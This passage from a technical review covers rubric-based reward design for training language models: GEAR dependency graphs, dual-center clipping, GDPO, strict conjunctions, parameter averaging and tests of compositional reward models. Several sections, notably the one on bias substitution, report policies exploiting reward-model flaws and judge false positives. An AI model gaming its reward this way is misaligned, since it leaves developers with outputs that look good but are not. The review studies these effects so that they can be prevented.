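Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used a narrower veto in *RUBAS*. They trained agents that use software tools and scored them on four dimensions: choice of tools, inputs to the tools, the final response and helpfulness. An agent that violates a strict criterion gets a penalty score on that dimension only, and its reward is still a weighted average of all four. If the penalty were −1, an agent with perfect scores of 1 on the other three dimensions would still get 0.5 under equal weights.

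The method lowered Qwen3-8B's average failure rate on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while a simpler rule-based reward lowered it to 24.2%. Loye and colleagues tested the weights and the dimensions separately, but not the strict criteria. Replacing their fixed weights with weights that a judge chose for each task changed safety by at most 3 points.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

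A gate makes every extra depend on every essential criterion, but real dependencies are often more specific. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on getting the facts right. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* introduces GEAR, a method in which a language model draws a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training.

For each criterion, the judge estimates the probability p that the response meets it. GEAR then reduces p according to how likely it is that the response meets the prerequisites:

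q = p · Πⱼ (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the adjusted probability for prerequisite j, and λⱼ is the share of credit that remains if that prerequisite fails. By default, λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. For example, a penalty for leaving out a caveat may apply only if the response gives medical advice. The reward is the usual weighted sum with q in place of p.

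In the chest pain example, a developer could make the ambulance a strong prerequisite for all four extras. P then gets 0.2 points for each extra, for a total score of 0.8/7 = 0.11, and Q ranks first with 0.43.

The next table compares this soft rule with a hard gate that opens at a probability of 0.5. In the example, the judge assigns a 90% probability that a response uses evidence well, and getting the facts right is a strong prerequisite.

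| Probability that the facts are right | Credit in a plain sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Near the threshold, a small change in the judge's estimate switches the hard gate from giving no credit to giving full credit, but changes GEAR's credit by only 0.07.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 across three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law after training on the plain sum, 64.0 with the hard gate and 72.6 with GEAR. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. The hard gate used the same graph as GEAR but scored lower than the plain sum, which ignores dependencies. The researchers suggest that the hard gate discarded valid credit when the judge's verdicts were noisy. In human-labeled cases, it kept 23% of the credit a response deserved under the graph, while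 GEAR kept 65%.

Much of the gain came from simply stating the dependencies. When the researchers wrote each prerequisite into the criterion's text and used a plain sum, the average for the two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. The dependencies also have to be correct. With Qwen2.5-7B on the medical benchmark, a graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7.

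Two people checked 180 links in the graphs and judged 91.7% of them valid, but they did not look for missing links. In GEAR, an unmet prerequisite can only reduce credit, so the graphs can't represent cases where meeting either of two criteria is enough, or where meeting both is worse than meeting one, as in the earlier example of summaries and two-sentence answers.

### Equal weights that do not count equally

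Since equalizing the gains of different criteria made rankings worse, as the first section described, Fan and colleagues propose a different repair. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores and leaves moderate ones alone. It collects the judge's scores for all criteria and all responses to a prompt, splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster, and takes the median of each, c₋ and c₊. It then clips every score d to the interval between them:

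h = min(c₊, max(c₋, d))

The reward is the average of the clipped scores. Suppose the library's judge gives 2 for meeting the criterion on brevity or citation and −2 for failing it, but 6 or −6 for the criterion on avoiding medical advice. Before clipping, a brief, sourced response that gives medical advice totals 2 + 2 − 6 = −2. A long, unsourced response without medical advice totals −2 − 2 + 6 = 2, so it scores higher even though it meets only one of the three criteria. If these are the only two responses, the medians are −2 and 2, so clipping changes 6 to 2 and −6 to −2. The brief response then scores higher, with a total of 2 against −2.

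Clipping can also fail. If the judge gave 12 or −12 on medical advice, the splitting rule would put the −12 in its own cluster and clip to the interval from −12 to 2, and the long, unsourced response would still win.

Clipping improved ranking modestly and improved training results more. With Mistral-7B as the judge, it raised the share of PointRubric groups in perfect order from 75.3% to 77.2%. With Qwen3.6-27B on a harder dataset, RubricHub-6, the share rose from 37.0% to 42.1%. Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts and tested it on WritingBench. The model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training with raw scores, 48.5 with scores converted to probabilities, and 52.2 with clipping. The raw and clipped runs differed only in the clipping, and the result held across three training seeds.

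In the ranking tests, the correct order ranked responses by the number of criteria they met. By that standard, P should rank above Q in the chest pain example because P meets four criteria and Q meets one. Clipping brings a sum closer to the equal-weight count the developer intended, but it does not reduce compensation. The paper also reports that using the official importance weights lowered the share of perfectly ordered groups in four of ten settings, but this finding is hard to interpret because the correct order ignored importance.

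### Different rewards with the same training signal

A training algorithm can also lose information after the formula produces a reward. GRPO standardizes the total reward within each group, while *GDPO* standardizes each reward separately before adding them. The table shows the resulting signals for a group of two responses scored on two yes-or-no criteria.

| Criteria met by each response | Total rewards | GRPO signals | GDPO signals |
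|---|---|---|---|
| None and one | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| None and both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| One and both | 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

Only GDPO gives a stronger signal when one response meets both criteria and the other meets neither. Its final step rescales the signals across the whole training batch, so that adding rewards does not make the signals grow.

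Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also preserve the difference, with signals of ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second. But when, without the division, the researchers trained a small model to call software tools, none of its outputs had the correct format, compared to 76.3% for GRPO and 80.7% for GDPO. Average accuracy on the tool-calling benchmark was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO.

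Standardizing each reward separately also changes how much each criterion counts. Suppose one of four responses meets only criterion A, two meet only criterion B and the last meets neither. The first three all have a total of 1, so GRPO gives them the same signal. GDPO gives the response that meets A a signal of 0.63 and each response that meets B a signal of 0.37, because fewer responses meet A. That may help a policy learn difficult criteria, but it can also give extra weight to rare criteria that are unimportant.

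GDPO does not always separate responses with equal totals. In the paper's example, two responses meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. According to the paper, GDPO should give one, but with equal weights each response's two standardized rewards cancel exactly.

GDPO also allows compensation. If P and Q from the chest pain example are the only two responses in a group, P gets 0.71 for each of the four extras and loses 3 × 0.71 on the ambulance. Its total signal is 0.71, so training still favors P. To prevent this, a developer also needs a gate or a conjunction. Tian and colleagues standardize each criterion separately and use a veto for pitfalls. If the judge can locate a sentence to cite as evidence for a criterion, they also limit that criterion's signal to the part of the response up to that sentence.

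### What strict conjunctions cost

A conjunction gives no credit for partial progress. Suppose a policy meets each of six criteria 70% of the time, independently. It meets all six in 12% of responses, so in a group of eight there is a 37% chance that no response passes. With ten criteria, that chance is 80%. When every response in a group gets the same reward, GRPO's signals are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

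This happened in the medical experiment when ProRubric merged all of a rubric's criteria into one group. In 63% to 66% of the sampled groups of responses, every response received the same reward. Appropriateness did not fall, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups of criteria. Using smaller groups of criteria or giving partial credit within each group reduces the problem, but both allow some compensation between criteria again.

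A conjunction is also more sensitive than a sum to a single wrong verdict. In a sum of 30 equally weighted criteria, one mistake moves the reward by 0.03. If the developer groups the criteria into five conjunctions of six, the same mistake can move the reward by 0.2, and a single conjunction of all 30 can drop from 1 to 0. In the chest pain rubric, if the judge overlooks the ambulance in a response that meets all five criteria, the weighted sum falls from 1 to 0.57, but the gated reward falls to 0.

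Even a good judge makes such mistakes fairly often. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of single criteria, but it got every criterion in a rubric (about three on average) right for only 87.3% of responses. It did worse on responses designed to earn undeserved credit, where its false positive rate was 18.0%. Under a gate, one false positive on an essential criterion can allow credit for all the extras, and training then reinforces whatever caused the error.

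## Experiments that train on single preferences and test combinations

The experiments that come closest to training on single preferences and testing combinations mostly study text generators, not reward models. A text generator may fail at a combination that a reward model would score correctly, because the generator has to produce a response that satisfies every preference, while the reward model only has to recognize such a response. If a text generator succeeds, that shows a network can recombine attributes it learned separately, but it doesn't show that a reward model trained on the same data would do so.

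### Held-out pairs of attributes

In controlled text generation, a model writes text with requested attributes, such as a topic and a length. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) compares two ways of steering GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. PrefixLM-NL reads a written request and continues from it. FUDGE-NL uses a classifier that reads the request and the text so far. FUDGE-NL then multiplies the probability of each possible next word by the classifier's estimate that the text will match the request.

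The held-out test covered one topic at a time, such as sports. Training requests for sports articles never mentioned a length, while requests for other topics did. The test then asked for sports articles of a particular length. A second version used Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, with the reviewer's rating in place of the topic. The table shows how often the text had both attributes.

| Dataset | Model | All pairs in training | Held-out pairs |
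|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | PrefixLM-NL | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| AG News | FUDGE-NL | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Yelp | PrefixLM-NL | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Yelp | FUDGE-NL | 64.0% | 4.6% |

The Yelp data has five ratings and five lengths, so picking one of the 25 combinations at random would succeed 4% of the time. FUDGE-NL did barely better than chance on held-out pairs. Its writing also deteriorated. On AG News, its perplexity, which measures how badly another language model predicts the text, rose from 12 to 57.

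This study tests generating models, but FUDGE-NL's classifier works much like a reward model because it scores text against a two-part request. The results suggest that its scores were wrong for new pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not have the classifier score finished texts, which would have tested this directly. The classifier also has a harder task than a reward model because it scores half-written text.

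They also built a version with a separate classifier for each attribute. With all pairs in training, it produced both attributes in 91.8% of AG News texts and 80.5% of Yelp texts, matching or beating the single classifier. They did not run the held-out test on this version, although it most resembles a set of single-preference reward models.

### How the choice of held-out combinations affects the result

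Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, tested ten generating systems on four collections of reviews. Their benchmark, CompMCTG, has between 8 and 40 combinations of attributes per collection and three ways of dividing them:

- Hold-Out leaves one combination out of training and repeats this for every combination.
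- ACD leaves out half of the combinations, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in training differ as much as possible from those in the test.
- Few-Shot trains on the smallest set of combinations in which every single attribute still appears.

The table gives accuracy on combinations from training, then on held-out ones. Joint systems learn the attributes together from text labeled with all of them. Separate systems learn a module for each attribute from text labeled with that attribute, then combine the modules.

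| System | Type | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Prefix | Joint | 83.8% → 80.4% | 81.2% → 69.8% | 79.9% → 57.6% |
| CTRL | Joint | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| Distribution-Lens | Separate | 84.8% → 55.6% | 85.5% → 49.5% | 87.8% → 51.5% |
| Prior | Separate | 73.6% → 49.9% | 78.2% → 50.1% | 85.2% → 51.7% |
| ChatGPT | Five examples in the prompt | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

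The separate systems come closest to learning preferences one at a time, and they lost 24 to 36 percentage points. The two joint systems lost 3 to 22 points, with the largest losses in the Few-Shot test.

These figures also understate how often the systems failed at the full combination. Zhong and colleagues averaged accuracy across attributes, so a text with the right sentiment but the wrong topic scores 50%. A system that averages 50% on two attributes could therefore have never got both right in the same text.

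One possible cause is that the training data did not separate the attributes. Suppose it contains only positive reviews of sports goods in the past tense and negative reviews of films in the present tense. A module for "positive" could then learn to write about sports, because that fits the training data equally well. Similarly, a reward model for citation could learn to reward length if all the well-sourced answers in its training data were long.

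Zhong and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the joint systems: a system treats a new combination like a similar one from training and ignores the attribute that changed. For example, a model whose positive sports texts in training were all in the past tense may keep using the past tense when someone asks for the present.

How researchers choose the held-out combinations can hide the problem. On one collection, leaving out a random half of the combinations produced almost no loss for CTRL or for another joint system, DCG. The ACD division reduced CTRL's accuracy by 5.7% of its original value and DCG's by 2.0%. The Few-Shot division reduced CTRL's by 14.0% and DCG's by 25.9%, so which system lost more accuracy depended on the division.

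Zhong and colleagues also tried to train systems to generalize. Their method, Meta-MCTG, takes a training step on a temporary copy of the model. It then tests the copy on combinations that rearrange the attributes from that step and adds the resulting loss to the original model's training loss. Training therefore favors changes that help with both the familiar combinations and the rearranged ones.

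The method improved accuracy on held-out combinations in 17 of 18 cases, by at most 3.6 points. In the best case, CTRL improved from 74.6% to 78.3%, while its accuracy on combinations seen in training was 86.1%. The method needs rearranged combinations in the training data, so it cannot help in the Few-Shot test. A developer could train a reward model this way by checking each update on a different pairing of the same preferences.

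### Multiplying policies

Another approach is to train a separate policy for each preference and combine the policies afterwards. In theory, this can match training on the summed rewards exactly. By the penalized-training solution from the first section, if πᵢ is the best policy for reward rᵢ and π₀ is the starting policy, exp(rᵢ/β) equals πᵢ/π₀ times a number that depends only on the prompt. The best policy for r₁ + r₂ is proportional to

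π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β) = π₀ · exp(r₁/β) · exp(r₂/β)

Substituting πᵢ/π₀ for each exponential gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · π₂(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

Suppose the starting policy gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four responses: one that is brief and sourced, one that is only brief, one that is only sourced and one that is neither. The brevity policy makes brief responses three times as likely as the others, so each brief response gets 0.375 and each of the others gets 0.125. The citation policy does the same for sourced responses. The formula gives the brief, sourced response 0.375 × 0.375 / 0.25 = 0.56. Each response with only one quality gets 0.19, and the last gets 0.06. Training on the summed rewards would give the same probabilities.

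Multiplying policies has the same weaknesses as adding rewards. For example, a high score on one preference can make up for a low score on another, and the product can't represent interactions between preferences. Multiplying is equivalent to a logical AND only if each reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good, as in the log-sigmoid transformation, and the judgments are independent.

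Also, the formula applies to the probabilities of complete responses, but a language model writes one word at a time. Suppose the brevity policy and the citation policy both open half of their answers with "In short". The brevity policy then always stops within one sentence, and the citation policy always adds a long list of sources. No complete answer that starts this way is possible under both policies, so the formula gives the opening zero probability. A program that multiplies the probabilities word by word would still produce "In short" half the time, and then have no continuation that both policies allow.

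### Averaging the parameters

Running several policies at once takes a lot of compute, so methods such as Reward Soup average the policies' parameters instead. If a response's log-probability were linear in the parameters, apart from the normalizing constant, this would average the policies' log-probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each policy's probability to its weight and multiplying the results. But a neural network is approximately linear in its parameters only for small changes to them, so the approximation can get worse as training moves the policies away from their starting point.

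Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a counterexample with just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Averaging these points gives (2, 0), where the average reward is −3.5. The best point for the average reward is (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. The second reward drops four times as fast as the first when y moves away from its ideal value, so the best compromise has a y closer to the second reward's ideal of −1. Averaging the parameters does not account for this difference.

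Xie and colleagues solve this by training each policy on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, they optimize one set of parameters for 60% of the first reward and 40% of the second, and another set with the weights reversed. The average of the two solutions is about (2, −0.58), which is almost perfect. But each policy trains on both rewards, so the method no longer learns preferences one at a time.

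*DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) also averaged parameters, combining a general reward model with language models specialized in mathematics and code. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 68.2% to 85.2% on mathematics comparisons and from 78.9% to 83.0% on code. Each comparison concerned either mathematics or code, so the results show that one model can gain two kinds of expertise by averaging, but they do not test whether it can apply two preferences to the same response.

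### Eight combinations of three preferences

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) averaged the parameters of policies trained on single preferences and tested the averaged policies on combinations not seen in training. They trained six policies from Tulu-7B, one for each side of three choices: simple or expert language, concise or informative answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. For each of the eight ways to pick one side of every choice, they averaged the three matching policies.

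GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared the answers with those from other methods on 50 prompts. The strongest alternative was a single policy trained on all eight combinations, with the average of three reward scores as its reward. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others.

| Method | Combinations in training | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged policies | None | 55.2% | 55.3% |
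| One policy, combined reward | All eight | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Imitating good answers for single preferences | None | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Instructions in the prompt, no extra training | None | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary training on general preferences | None | 43.6% | 46.7% |

In direct comparisons, the averaged policies beat the policy trained on combinations 53.0% of the time when GPT-4 judged, but only 43.8% when people did. By either measure, averaging policies trained on one preference each gave results fairly close to those from training one policy on every combination.

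Jang and colleagues then added sassy and sarcastic styles, which increased the number of combinations to 16. The averaging method needed only two new policies, while the other method required retraining on all 16 combinations. The averaged policies won 59.1% of the non-tied comparisons judged by GPT-4.

This is good evidence about models that generate answers, but it does not test whether an answer satisfies all the preferences at once. The judges compared two answers on each preference separately. A win counted as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and the answer with the higher total won. An answer could therefore win by being simpler and friendlier, even if it was much too long for a user who had asked for a short one. Jang and colleagues also chose which version of each policy to test by its average reward on the same 50 prompts, which may have improved the results.

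### New weights on familiar rewards

*One Model for All* tests a narrower kind of generalization. Its method, MOC, trains one Llama model to trade off a helpfulness reward against either a humor or a harmlessness reward, according to numerical weights in the prompt. The training weights ranged from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.

*One Model for All* then tested the trained model on four random sets of new weights. The model's average rewards still followed the weights, with no obvious loss of quality, and mostly beat those of RiC, a method that puts target reward values in the prompt. But a new weight of 0.37 lies between two training weights, 0.3 and 0.4, and the paper itself calls the test interpolation. The model had also trained on both rewards together from the start. The experiment shows that a generative model can learn a smooth trade-off, but not that it could follow a new rule,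 such as requiring a minimum of both qualities.

### Whether preference pairs can teach a conjunction

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) concludes that training on preferences cannot teach a model to satisfy two requirements at once. The model had to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" using at least one agentic trait, such as "confident", and one communal trait, such as "caring". The prompt did not mention this requirement, so the model had to learn it from training.

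Mahesh trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. Supervised training used 750 sentences that contained both an agentic and a communal trait. DPO used 750 pairs in which the chosen sentence had both kinds of trait and the rejected one was unbalanced. After supervised training, 99.9% of the model's sentences had both. After DPO, about 4.5% did, while 18% had only an agentic trait, 11% had only a communal trait and 66% had neither.

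Mahesh argues that a preference pair shows only that one response is better than another, not that both traits are necessary. Mahesh is right that a relative loss does not directly control how often a model produces a given type of sentence, but preferences can still encode a requirement for both traits. For example, a Bradley-Terry reward can give 2 points to sentences with both traits and 0 to all others.

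A policy trained on such a reward can also satisfy the requirement almost every time. Suppose the starting model includes both traits in 0.1% of its sentences. With Mahesh's penalty strength of 0.1, a reward difference of 1.15 points is enough to raise that share to 99% in the best policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference means people choose the balanced sentence 76% of the time, whereas in Mahesh's data the balanced sentence won every time.

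The training pairs may explain the result better. In Mahesh's example, the rejected sentence has only agentic traits. If the other rejected sentences also had only one kind of trait, no pair compared a balanced sentence with a sentence that had neither. A reward of 2 for both traits, 0 for one and 5 for neither would then fit every pair. DPO can also widen the gap between two sentences while making both less likely. If training makes the balanced sentence half as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, the loss improves, but the lost probability goes to other sentences. That would be consistent with 66% of sentences having neither trait, though Mahesh does not report how these probabilities changed during training.

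The two methods also had different learning rates, which control the size of each training step. Supervised training used 0.0002 and DPO used 0.00005, and both ran for three passes through the data. Some of the difference could therefore come from DPO's smaller steps. Mahesh did not test DPO with other learning rates or penalty strengths.

The study also tested what the model wrote rather than how it ranked sentences. A DPO-trained model is an implicit reward model, so Mahesh could have used it to score new sentences. If DPO had raised the share of balanced sentences from 0.1% to 4.5%, the model would still rarely write them, but the average increase in their probability would correspond to a positive reward. A low rate of balanced sentences therefore does not show that the implicit reward ranks them incorrectly.

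Neither method had to generalize to a new combination, because every good training example already contained both kinds of trait. The supervised model used all 100 possible pairs of trait words, which Mahesh takes as a sign that it learned the structure. But if the 750 training sentences used randomly chosen words, they almost certainly contained nearly all those pairs.

### What reward models learn from their training data

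Reward models can do well on familiar comparisons by learning features that usually accompany good responses, but these features can mislead them when preferences combine in a new way. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied this in scalar reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B and trained on data from PRISM and Community Alignment.

The study trained 25 copies of the model on different subsets of each dataset. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 copies and absent for the other five. The study measured memorization as the probability a model gives to the correct choice when it has trained on that comparison, minus the probability when it has not. It then checked which of 84 features, such as length and politeness, and which information about the users and the models that wrote the responses, predicted the results.

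The reward models memorized many comparisons that should have been easy, in which the user rated one response much higher than the other. In PRISM, they also learned to favor the style of particular language models. In Community Alignment, they memorized the choices of people recruited in a particular wave. On new comparisons, the models relied heavily on simple signs of quality, such as length and compliance with the request. They tended to get exceptions right only after training on them, including cases where the user preferred a very short answer or a refusal.

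This study tests reward models directly, but its labels are overall choices, so it cannot show how the models combine separate preferences. It also finds associations rather than causes. Still, it suggests how a reward model could look accurate on single preferences but fail on combinations.

Suppose the sourced answers in a citation dataset are all long and the unsourced ones are all short. A citation model that gives 2 points to long answers and nothing for sources would rank every training pair correctly. A developer then adds a brevity model that gives 1 point to short answers. A short, sourced answer gets 1 point and a long, unsourced answer gets 2, so the combined reward prefers the answer that satisfies neither preference. This is a verification error in the citation model, though it looks like a composition error because it first appears in the combination. Testing the citation model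 on short, sourced answers would reveal it.

### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

Developers often add a length penalty to stop a reward model from favoring long answers. The penalized reward is a weighted sum of general quality and brevity. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a policy by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens.

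| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. The policy's confidence predicted less reliably whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

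Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that removing the reward for one flaw leads the policy to exploit another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers highly because those answers sound confident.

The experiment tests a policy, but it also shows a limit of testing reward models on fixed sets of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the problem or makes responses worse, even if the true reward of every response is known. Their proof uses four setups that differ only in the starting policy. All four have identical test results, but training leads to different outcomes.

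They also re-examined a published correction for length bias in five reward models. Across all prompts in AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average strength of the reward-length correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length bias. A policy learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so the overall correlation overstated how well the correction worked.

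### Training pairs that separate AND from addition

Two yes-or-no preferences allow four kinds of response. The table shows how often a person would choose the first response in each pair under two rules. Addition gives a response 1 point for each preference it satisfies, while a strict AND gives it 2 points for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

| Pair | Addition | Strict AND |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only, against neither | 73% | 50% |
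| Sourced only, against neither | 73% | 50% |
| Both, against brief only | 73% | 88% |
| Both, against sourced only | 73% | 88% |
| Both, against neither | 88% | 88% |
| Brief only, against sourced only | 50% | 50% |

Comparing a response that satisfies both preferences with one that satisfies neither cannot distinguish the rules. Comparing "both" with a response that satisfies one preference, as Mahesh did, is not enough either, because addition would also give 88% if each preference were worth 2 points. The training data also needs comparisons between responses that satisfy one preference and responses that satisfy neither. Under a strict AND, people are indifferent between these, so the developer has to record ties or collect repeated choices. Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, used only pairs without ties. Under a strict AND, excluding ties would remove the evidence that a single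 preference has no value alone.

A developer can test a reward model on the same four kinds of response by calculating

r(both) − r(brief only) − r(sourced only) + r(neither)

The result is 0 for addition, 2 for the strict AND in the table, and −2 for an OR that gives 2 points for satisfying at least one preference. Any amount that the reward model adds for the prompt cancels out.

A softer kind of AND, such as a log-sigmoid sum, can also give 0, because it scores a response that satisfies one preference higher than one that satisfies neither. To distinguish it from ordinary addition, an experiment needs responses of varying quality, such as one that is acceptable on both preferences and another that is excellent on one and poor on the other.

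The held-out test from the first section can use the same comparisons. The reward model should learn each preference in the held-out pair from responses of all four kinds, so that neither preference is a clue to the other. It should learn both rules, addition and AND, from other pairs. The test would then change only the rule stated in the prompt. If the model had learned the rules, its percentages would change from those in the first column to those in the second, whereas a model that always adds would give the same percentages under both instructions.

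The responses should also vary in style and confidence independently of the two preferences, so that the reward model cannot rank them correctly by relying on either trait. If the developer plans to train a policy on the reward, the test should include responses from the trained policy, which may exploit reward model errors that ordinary responses do not reveal.
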